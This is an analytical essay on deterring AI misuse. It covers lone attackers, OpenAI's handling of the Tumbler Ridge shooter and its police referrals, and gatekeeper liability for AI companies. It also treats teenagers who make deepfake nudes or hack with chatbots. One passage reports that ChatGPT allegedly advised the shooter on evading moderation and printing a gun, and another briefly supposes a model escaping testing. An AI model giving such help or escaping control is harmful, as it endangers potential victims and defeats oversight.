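Some scholars doubt that many actors are undeterrable. They developed this argument in response to a view common after the attacks of September 2001, that deterrence could not work on terrorists who were willing to die and had no territory to threaten. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a 2002 study for the research organisation RAND, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins replied that a terrorist group is a system with many parts. Threats may not deter a suicide attacker, but the group also needs leaders, financiers, recruiters and suppliers, many of whom have money, families and positions they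 want to keep.

Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva went further in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06), arguing that even highly motivated groups have political goals, and that a state can threaten those goals when threats to life and liberty fail. For example, a group fighting for regional autonomy may avoid helping a global terrorist network if doing so would ruin any chance of a settlement. They supported the argument with a study of armed groups in the southern Philippines.

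*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero, 2005) examined attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003. Attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints, and fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. However, these policies had a significant effect only on non-terrorist hijackings. Many of the non-terrorist hijackers wanted money or passage to another country, and would gain nothing if they ended up in prison.

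The objection refutes the claim that all terrorists are undeterrable, and it shows that "terrorist" is too broad a category to be useful here. It is weaker against the claim that some individuals are undeterrable. Much of what this literature counts as deterrence is deterrence by denial, which is really prevention, such as guarding a target so well that an attack would probably fail. That can discourage even a person who is willing to die, since few want to die for nothing. Threatening financiers and suppliers works by depriving the attacker of help, and leaves the attacker as determined as before.

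That strategy is much less useful against a person acting alone, who has no leaders or political programme for a state to threaten. AI could make such people more capable. If a chatbot can give advice that once had to come from a human expert, the attacker no longer depends on an accomplice who might have been afraid of prison. The AI company then takes the accomplice's place, and like the accomplice, it has a great deal to lose and can refuse to help.

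### Attackers who expect to die

People who expect to die in their own attack are the clearest case of undeterrable actors. Most know that killing is illegal, and many expect the police to identify them, with some leaving a statement to make sure of it. But a court cannot punish them once they are dead, and people who intend to lose their lives have little else that a court could take. An attacker who expects a 95% chance of dying expects at most a 5% chance of being punished, so a longer sentence adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

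Some attackers welcome punishment because they want a trial to publicize their cause, or want to be remembered. For them, the punishment term f in Becker's formula is negative, because the supposed penalty is a reward. Raising the probability of punishment therefore makes the attack more attractive to them, even though certainty is usually the most effective part of a threat.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general argument about technology and this kind of actor in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He assumes that human motives vary widely, and that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. At present they lack the means. If someone discovered a cheap and easy way to cause mass destruction, as nuclear weapons would have been if anyone could have made one at home, deterring almost everyone would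 no longer be enough, because a handful of the remaining people could cause the catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need far stronger policing, able to stop individuals before they act, unless it could keep the technology out of people's hands.

Actors who cannot be deterred matter even if they are very rare, because so many people use AI. If a billion people use chatbots and one in ten million of them cannot be deterred, there are 100 such users. A control that stops 99% of them leaves one, which would be an excellent result for an ordinary crime but might be a disaster for a weapon that could kill millions.

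Nobody knows how large the residual risk is, and ordinary suicidal attackers are a poor guide to it. Most have a grievance against particular people or places and show no sign of wanting to end civilisation. Anyone who did want that would also need the patience and skill to use the technology, however easy it became. The risk may therefore be smaller than a count of mass killers might suggest, but neither point makes a threat more likely to work.

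Several attackers who died in 2025 and 2026 had consulted a chatbot beforehand. Las Vegas police said that a soldier who shot himself as his vehicle exploded outside a hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had used ChatGPT to prepare. US federal investigators said that the man who died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also used an AI chat program to prepare. He objected to bringing people into existence, which puts him closer than most to Bostrom's residual, although he attacked a single building. In Connecticut, a man who called ChatGPT his "best friend" killed his mother and then himself. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, he believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. Threats may have failed to deter him both because he was probably too deluded to weigh consequences and because he did not survive to face any.

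These cases show that such people use chatbots, but not that the attacks would have failed without one. A person can learn a good deal from an ordinary search engine. The case that changed company policy, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raised a different issue because the company had noticed the user months earlier.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. After human reviewers examined the account, the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at a nearby school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives her age as 18.

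The ban was the only measure OpenAI took against her at the time. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged that the company already had a system for finding banned users who return, and that it had missed her. Losing an account was unlikely to deter someone prepared to die, so the ban could work only by keeping her off ChatGPT.

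OpenAI said it did not call the police because the conversations did not reveal "credible and imminent planning". Its staff had disagreed. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. Owen and Hayes (2026) told Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times. The victims' lawyers allege that the safety team recommended calling the police and that executives overruled it. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, a column on the case by a Korean lawyer (Jung, 2026).

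Jung also points out that nobody has proved that a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received it eight months in advance, with no date and perhaps no target. They might have visited, found no grounds to act and left. They might instead have removed guns from the house or arranged a psychiatric assessment. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to disclose evidence that would help to settle this, including the conversations themselves and the company's internal messages.

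### When companies warn the police

Before the shooting, OpenAI's published rule was that human reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The word "imminent" makes this rule hard to apply to people planning an attack months ahead. They may have decided to attack without settling on a day, and they have no reason to tell a chatbot everything.

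O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health and law enforcement experts. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company could refer the case. Under the newer rules, the letter says, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. At least part of the change therefore seems to have come before the shooting. The letter does not mention a review of accounts closed under the older, stricter rule, although such a review might have found this one.

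Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that Canadian ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not quickly change its practices. OpenAI promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that month, kept both the requirement of an "imminent and credible risk" and the more flexible way of judging it.

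Later changes involved parents, not only the police, and added barriers to using ChatGPT. In July OpenAI said it would tell parents with linked accounts when a teenager had broken its rules on violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations.

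OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but the number of referrals alone is not enough to establish that. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular statistics.

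A warning to the police before an attack works by incapacitation, although reporting someone to people who can make arrests looks like part of the process of punishment. Police can detain the person, take away weapons or keep the person away from a likely victim, and none of this requires the person to fear anything. Only incapacitation does much to stop an attacker who expects to die. A report made after the attack would come too late to prevent it, and if the attacker had died, there would be nobody to punish.

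In one case in Brazil, according to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. While detained, he could not have carried out an attack, whatever he intended. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If he never meant to carry out the plans, he lost nearly two months of freedom because of what he typed.

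Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid, because real attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be a real attacker. Human reviewers can discard most of the false alarms, but they will miss people like Van Rootselaar if they insist on strong evidence, and will send police to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers if they accept weak evidence.

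This is one reason some critics of OpenAI do not want it to report more people. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues instead for more openness about how AI companies handle such cases. A lower threshold for reporting could also discourage people with violent thoughts from discussing them with a chatbot that might direct them to help. The argument for lowering it is stronger for threats against life from someone who seems ready to die, because the company cannot count on any later penalty to deter that person.

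Referral also works only if a company can see the conversation. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to flag, and someone may switch to such a model after a ban or after hearing that OpenAI reports ChatGPT users. Then only people outside the conversation, such as relatives, teachers or weapons sellers, can notice and warn the police.

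## Holding a third party liable instead

The law can threaten a third party who is able to block a wrongful act and fears a penalty, as well as punishing the wrongdoer or blocking the act directly. For example, a bar can refuse to serve a drunk customer who plans to drive home. If it serves the customer anyway, in some American states anyone the customer injures while driving can sue the bar. The customer may be too drunk to think about arrest, but the owner can consider the risk of losing the business. A third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding a service is called a gatekeeper, and gatekeeper liability makes it legally responsible for failing to do so.

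AI companies are gatekeepers too, because they can refuse a request, close an account or warn the police. Most of them also have a lot to lose, so liability can deter them. But a company held liable for its users' crimes will turn away some people who would not have committed any, and it may have to pay for crimes it could not have stopped.

### Kraakman's conditions

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might have prevented it. He was thinking mostly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions he proposed. In simpler words, they are:

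1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, since a gatekeeper that has to be suspicious becomes harder for everyone to deal with.

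He distinguished several jobs a gatekeeper can do. A bouncer turns away people who look like trouble, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower tells the authorities. An AI company can do all of these. It acts as a bouncer when it uses classifiers, and as a chaperone when it monitors an account over several months. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI acted as a bouncer when it banned the future attacker, and the victims' families say it should have been a whistleblower.

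### Wrongdoers who are anonymous or cannot pay

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), the law professors Lichtman and Posner applied this reasoning to computer viruses. People who write viruses are hard to trace, and those the police do catch cannot pay for damage that may run to billions of dollars. Prison is a poor substitute, because when the chance of capture is very small, no workable sentence is long enough to deter. Internet service providers are much easier to find, and Lichtman and Posner argued that the law should hold them liable, to some degree, for malicious code that their subscribers create or pass on.

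If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, it makes little difference whether the law holds the driver or the employer liable, because they can divide the risk between them by contract. But suppose the driver has $10,000 and injures someone so badly that the damages come to $200,000. If only the driver is liable, the driver and employer together never pay more than $10,000, so the business will spend too little on brakes and training. Making the employer liable removes the $10,000 limit.

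Where the wrongdoer is out of reach, Lichtman and Posner consider two further factors. The first is control, meaning that the third party is well placed to detect or deter the act. The second is what economists call activity level, or how much of an activity takes place. Even an employer that can do nothing more to make its drivers careful will charge more and deliver less if it has to pay for their accidents, which is the right result if deliveries are dangerous. For internet providers, Lichtman and Posner rely mainly on control. For example, a provider could notice a sudden spike in a subscriber's traffic and slow the connection or phone the subscriber to ask why.

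They do not think control is enough to justify liability. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring its customers more closely, but the monitoring would invade their privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls, and crank calls do too little harm to justify it.

A 2012 working paper, announced on the blog Technology Liberation Front, replied that internet providers already had informal rules for preventing, punishing and repairing the harm from malicious software. If so, Kraakman's second condition fails, and lawsuits add costs to work that the industry would do anyway. The paper gives a reason not to assume that companies without legal liability do nothing, but it does not show that the providers did enough.

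### An AI company whose user commits a crime

Suppose a fraudster abroad uses a chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners into sending money. Ordinary penalties are unlikely to deter someone the police can't identify or arrest, so the case for holding the chatbot company liable is fairly strong. The case is weaker if the user has savings and a verified account and lives near the victim, because the threat of prosecution may be enough to deter that user.

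The company has some reason to stop the fraud, since bad publicity drives customers away. But the pensioners are not its customers, and it doesn't bear their losses. Suppose better monitoring would cost $2 million a year, prevent $10 million of fraud and save the company $500,000 in lost business. Without liability, the company would lose $1.5 million a year by installing it. If the company must pay for any fraud that reasonable monitoring would have stopped, installing it is much cheaper than going without.

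An AI company is better placed than a telephone company to detect a crime, because its software already processes every word and writes half of the conversation. A user who asks for 5,000 versions of the same urgent message from a grandchild is fairly conspicuous, but one who asks for a single polite request to send payment to a new account is not, since an honest bookkeeper might ask for the same text. Detection is easiest when the request itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, and hardest when only the user's purpose is dangerous. At Tumbler Ridge, the company did detect something, and the dispute is about what it should have done next.

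**Can it block the crime reliably?** Jailbreaks, second accounts and the availability of other models make this doubtful. In court filings that became public in December 2026, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and advised her over 500 times to seek professional help, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI also says that she eventually wrote that she disliked the new model and would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. ChatGPT may not have refused every dangerous request, since *Mother Jones* had reported that it gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun.

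If she did take her questions elsewhere, this was displacement, in which misconduct moves to another tool, target or place when one route closes. Displacement reduces the value of gatekeeper liability but doesn't eliminate it. If a model refuses to help 100 fraudsters and 60 of them find another model that works as well, the refusal has still stopped 40. The law could stop more by making every provider liable instead of only the largest. Liability also works better for the strongest models, when a crime needs abilities that no other model has.

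Liability could lead companies to turn away lawful users. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, Hamdani worried that internet providers would exclude too many people, because a provider does not receive the full value of what its users do online. Suppose an AI company earns $20 a year from a customer who gets $200 of value a year from the service, and liability adds an expected $30 a year to the cost of serving that customer. The company loses money on the account and may close it, even though the service does far more good than harm.

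Lichtman and Posner answer that almost every seller receives less than the full value of what it sells. The company in this example could raise its price to $60 and keep the customer. They argue that the real difficulty is benefits to other people, which the customer won't pay for. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to find security flaws in free software helps thousands of strangers, but may give up if the price triples or the model refuses to discuss flaws. Lichtman and Posner would subsidise such users and keep the liability in place, just as a town enforces the health code even against a restaurant that brings trade to its neighbours.

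Their answer works better when companies raise prices than when they refuse service. A subsidy can't help the volunteer if the company avoids the whole subject as too risky, and many chatbot users pay nothing, so the company has no price to adjust. A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, reduces the problem because a careful company can keep serving risky customers without paying for all their crimes. Together, the conditions support liability for a narrow group of serious harms that a company can recognise from the conversation, and give much less support to liability for every fraud.

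### Ball's case for a safe harbour

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues that tort liability, the law of suing for injuries, is a bad way to govern misuse of the most advanced models. He accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes from testing and defrauds people, but he objects to making it pay for what customers do.

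Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a criminal uses its electricity. These technologies have so many uses that holding their suppliers liable for every misuse would make them pay for almost all the harm in a civilisation. Negligence law normally limits a company's liability to harms it could reasonably have foreseen. Ball thinks this limit fails for AI because intelligence plays a part in everything people do, so almost any misuse is foreseeable.

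Ball's other objections are practical. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, even if the startup was more to blame. And only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, while most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

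Ball does not want developers to escape responsibility altogether. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he writes, it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with them alone. He proposes an exchange:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety and security standards and audit developers once a year.
- Developers may choose to join one. Those that meet its standards get a safe harbour, meaning that nobody can sue them in tort for harm that users cause by misusing their models.
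- A developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
- If the commission finds that a private body was negligent, it can revoke that body's licence, which removes the protection from every developer the body had certified. This is meant to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient one.

He also offers weaker versions. The safe harbour might apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million of damage, or the law might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

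In Shavell's terms, Ball would replace a harm-based sanction with an act-based one. A developer that failed an audit would lose its protection even if no one had been hurt. This is an advantage where harm is rare and enormous, because an auditor can find a missing safeguard before a disaster, while a jury would consider it only afterward.

The comparison with electricity is less convincing. Lichtman and Posner would spare the telephone company because monitoring would sacrifice too much privacy and too many calls to prevent a small amount of harm. That trade-off can come out differently when a company already screens conversations and a user wants to make a weapon. Ball's argument about foreseeability and amateur standards is stronger, but a legislature could answer much of it by listing the harms that developers must guard against, without granting immunity for everything else.

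Suing the richest party is also less of a flaw here than Ball suggests, because gatekeeper liability is meant to reach someone who can pay when the wrongdoer can't. It goes wrong if the rich party couldn't have prevented the harm, as might be true of a company that supplied a model to somebody else's agent.

Ball's exchange also depends on the liability it removes. A developer that expects to pay $50 million a year in damages has a strong reason to accept audits in return for protection, but one that expects to win every case has almost none. The commission may also hesitate to use its main sanction, revoking a licence, because that would expose careful developers to liability along with careless ones.

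Critics of gatekeeping have broader doubts that also apply to AI. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is very hard to justify, because lawmakers must show that adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than penalizing only the individuals and firms at fault. Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that badly designed rules give private enforcers unaccountable power. For example, a chatbot company that fears lawsuits may ban people on weak evidence, and those people have no right to a hearing.

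### The law in 2025 and 2026

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot company is liable to people its users hurt. The suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting may be the first big test. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits over the shooting by early September. British Columbia then also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

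The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company denies having the special duty of a psychotherapist, who may have to give a warning when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, whereas OpenAI had an account and some text. But OpenAI had reviewers whose job was to judge such text, and they had already found it alarming enough to justify a ban.

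OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A rule that made companies liable only for dangers they know about could discourage them from looking. Zittrain describes two cases about defamatory messages online. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed it had not screened what users posted. In 1995 its rival Prodigy lost that protection because it did screen posts. An AI company could likewise stop reviewing conversations to avoid liability. A duty to take reasonable care in looking for danger avoids this problem, because a company that failed to look could still be liable.

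Congress responded to the Prodigy problem in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of what other people post. It is the main liability shield already in force, but it fits poorly with chatbots, which compose their own answers. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false statements its AI had made about an activist, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court went further and treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own words, as a post under Techdirt's *liability* tag describes. Both cases concern what an AI wrote about someone, and neither makes a company responsible for a user's later crime, but they do make it harder for a company to argue that its AI's answers are someone else's speech.

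Section 230 still protects companies that only distribute other people's products. In September 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss claims over fraudulent apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend them (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The law now protects companies less in the western states. A company there can no longer appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, and may first have to go through a long and costly lawsuit (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Cope, who works for the digital rights group EFF, objects that this will hurt small services as well as large ones.

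Proposals in Congress could expand or limit AI developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help people who are not a developer's customers sue it, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Senate draft that Stan described would create a duty of care but override state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). An ordinary negligence suit does not obviously fall under that phrase, although defendants would probably argue that it does.

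Other bills have proposed limiting developers' liability. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered legal protection in injury suits to developers certified by private bodies, much as Ball suggests. The federal RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish technical details. That bill addresses mistakes in professional work and would do little about criminals.

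### Gatekeepers out of reach

Threatening a gatekeeper works only if the gatekeeper can be deterred. Lichtman and Posner say in a footnote that they assume the gatekeeper can be identified and can pay, and that this assumption may not hold when the harm is catastrophic. A startup with $50 million has no more to lose from a $10 billion disaster than from a $50 million one. A developer abroad may ignore an American judgment, unless it has assets or customers in the United States.

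A downloaded model may have no gatekeeper, since the developer isn't involved when someone uses it. Zittrain described the same problem with file-sharing programs that ran without a central service. He expected regulators who had no intermediary to threaten to turn to the people who wrote the software and demand programs that could be changed or recalled after installation. Nobody can recall model weights from a stranger's computer, so legal threats against the developer are effective only before it publishes them.

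Ball objects that liability for open-weight models would amount to strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, because keeping the weights private would always have been safer. Lichtman and Posner offer a partial answer. They criticise courts for excusing companies that voluntarily gave up control, such as taxi firms that make each cab a separate corporation, because this rewards companies for making themselves helpless. Developers have far better reasons to publish weights than avoiding lawsuits, including research and competition, so courts should not treat publication as a trick. But developers still choose to publish, and could fairly be held liable for doing so carelessly, for example by releasing a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

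Even a well-judged rule of that kind does nothing about model weights that are already public. Only a later gatekeeper, such as a DNA supplier that refuses the order or a bank that holds up the payment, can stop someone who runs them at home.

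## Minors

Deterrence is weak against teenagers who misuse AI, even though courts can reach most of them and classmates often know who they are. The law deliberately reduces penalties for children, so teenagers have less to lose, and they give less weight than adults do to losses that are months or years away. Some also don't know that what they are doing is a crime.

Long sentences are a poor threat to people who heavily discount the future. Suppose each year of delay cuts the weight an adult gives to a day in custody by 5%, and the weight a teenager gives it by half. A ten-year sentence is then about 77% worse than a five-year one to the adult, but only 3% worse to the teenager, who gives the later years almost no weight. The teenager also gives a sentence that starts two years after the offence a quarter of the weight of one that starts immediately.

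### Whether harsher penalties deter young people

The best-known evidence that minors respond to punishment comes from the economist Steven Levitt. His *Juvenile Crime and Punishment* (1997; journal version 1998) compared American states as they became harsher or more lenient toward young offenders. From 1978 to 1993, punishment per crime fell 20% for juveniles and rose 60% for adults, while violent crime rose 107% among juveniles and 52% among adults. Levitt estimated that juvenile violent crime would have risen only 74% if juvenile punishment had kept pace with adult punishment, so the difference in punishment accounts for about 60% of the gap in crime growth. By his estimate, 10% more punishment reduced violent crime by roughly 4%.

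In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) object that annual figures like Levitt's can mix deterrence with incapacitation, the effect of locking up more teenagers. To separate the two, they used Florida felony arrests from 1995 to 2002, with exact dates of birth and offence. Floridians who commit a crime on or after their 18th birthday face the adult system, which is much harsher than the juvenile courts that normally handle younger offenders. Little else that affects crime changes overnight, so a sudden drop in offending at that birthday would be due to deterrence.

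Lee and McCrary found almost no deterrent effect at 18. The odds of offending fell by about 1.8%, and the data rule out a fall of 11% or more. They conclude that 10% longer sentences would cut young people's offending by at most 1.3%, and that the most likely reason is that young people have short time horizons. They did find an incapacitation effect, as people arrested just after turning 18 committed fewer offences over the next 30 days than people arrested just before.

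Lee and McCrary's design isolates deterrence better than Levitt's but covers a narrower group. Everyone in their sample had a felony arrest before 17, whereas Levitt's figures include first-time offenders, who may have more to lose. Their study also compares a heavy penalty with a lighter one rather than with none, and the chance of getting caught stays the same. In the Danish DNA study, younger offenders did respond when that chance rose. Teenagers are therefore better described as under-deterred than undeterrable, and a quick, likely consequence should work better on them than a severe one.

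Making the threat more vivid can backfire. In "Scared Straight" programmes, teenagers in trouble or at risk of it visit a prison and meet inmates. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022), in *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, reviewed nine American trials with 946 participants, almost all male. Each trial randomly or almost randomly assigned participants to a visit or to no programme. In the seven trials with usable official records, the odds of offending afterwards were 1.68 times as high for those assigned to a visit (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of the teenagers assigned to no programme offended, that would mean 42% of those assigned to a visit did.

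These trials date from 1967 to 1992 and tested a frightening demonstration, not a change in penalties. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a police officer describing prison at a school assembly will stop anyone from misusing AI.

### Fake nude images of classmates

A "nudify" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. The user needs no skill and can take the photograph from Instagram or a yearbook. In the best-documented American case, two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, made about 350 images showing at least 59 girls under 18 (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*).

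In March 2026 a juvenile court found the boys, by then 16, responsible for 59 felony counts. The judge gave each six months of probation, community service and $12,000 in restitution (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If they meet certain conditions, the court will erase their records after two years (2 News, *AI Abuse Images Pennsylvania School*, 2026). The judge said that neither had apologised in court (News From The States) and that adults would probably have gone to state prison for the same acts (LatestLY).

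The punishment was slow as well as light. Families of 13 students are suing the school and some unidentified AI companies. They allege that the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 but neither reported it nor investigated properly, and that the boys went on making images until at least May 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026). If this is true, the boys had six months to conclude that nothing would happen to them, and they were sentenced 28 months after the tip.

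Other cases from 2026 began with faster and sometimes harsher measures:

- In June, police in Knightdale, North Carolina, obtained a secured custody order for a teenage boy who faces several charges of sexual exploitation of a minor (Littlehales (2026), in *Parents*).
- In September, a middle-school student in Henderson, Kentucky, was in a juvenile detention centre, facing charges over images of two children (Adams (2026), in *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images*).
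- In November, boys at a North Carolina middle school faced juvenile charges over images of girls aged 13 and 14, which they had made from a softball photo (Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026)).

Nobody has a good count of such cases. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* maps 88 incidents at schools in 28 countries, but many of the news stories it draws on don't give the number of victims. UNICEF estimates from surveys in 11 countries that 1.2 million children had sexual deepfakes made of them in a year, but that figure includes images made by adults.

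WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* cites other surveys. One in eight teenagers told the child protection group Thorn that they knew someone who had been a target. In 2024, 15% of students told the Center for Democracy and Technology that they knew of deepfakes linked to their school. These surveys measure how many students have heard about such images, which is far more than the number who appear in them, because a whole school can hear about a single incident.

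The number of AI-generated abuse images reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Education Week (2025). But these figures cover offenders of every age, and better detection by companies can raise them even if the number of offenders stays the same.

### Computer crime with a chatbot's help

In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had allegedly used ChatGPT to help write the program they used to do it. That December, police arrested a 17-year-old who had allegedly used a chatbot in an attack on the operator of an internet café chain. The attack may have exposed the personal data of about seven million customers. Japan sends suspects under 20 to a family court first, which can order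 probation or a stay in a juvenile training school instead of a criminal trial.

Chatbots reduce how much a beginner needs to know to break into computers, though teenagers did so long before chatbots existed, and these boys might have managed without one. Sites called booters had already done the same for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to young people annoyed by an opponent in a video game. About a quarter of referrals to the cybercrime prevention team at Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) involve people who used booters.

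Booters have existed for more than a decade, so researchers have been able to measure how their users respond to arrests, website closures and warnings. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of attacks, recorded with decoy machines that attackers mistook for useful equipment. Some sentences in that period were severe for the offender's age. One British 17-year-old received 12 months in a young offenders' institution and had to pay his victim more than £1,000. Yet widely reported sentences had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, which fits Lee and McCrary's finding that the severity of punishment has little effect on young people.

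### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is the main U.S. federal response to fake nude images. One part threatens people who publish these images with punishment, and the other requires platforms to remove them.

The criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, including a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photograph. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult, and three years if it shows someone under 18 and the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. Courts must also order restitution and confiscate any personal property used in the offence, such as a laptop. Confiscation is a mild form of incapacitation, though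 the property may be easy to replace.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's higher penalties for offences "involving minors" depend on the victim's age. The Act has no separate rule for offenders under 18. Federal prosecutors normally leave them to state juvenile courts, so a 14-year-old is very unlikely to face three years in federal prison. The first person convicted under the Act, in April 2026, was an adult from Ohio, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

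The Act does not make it an offence to create an image or show it to friends on a phone, but state law may cover both. The boys in Lancaster, for example, were held responsible for making the images. The Act also excludes images that already count as child pornography under older federal law, which has heavier penalties.

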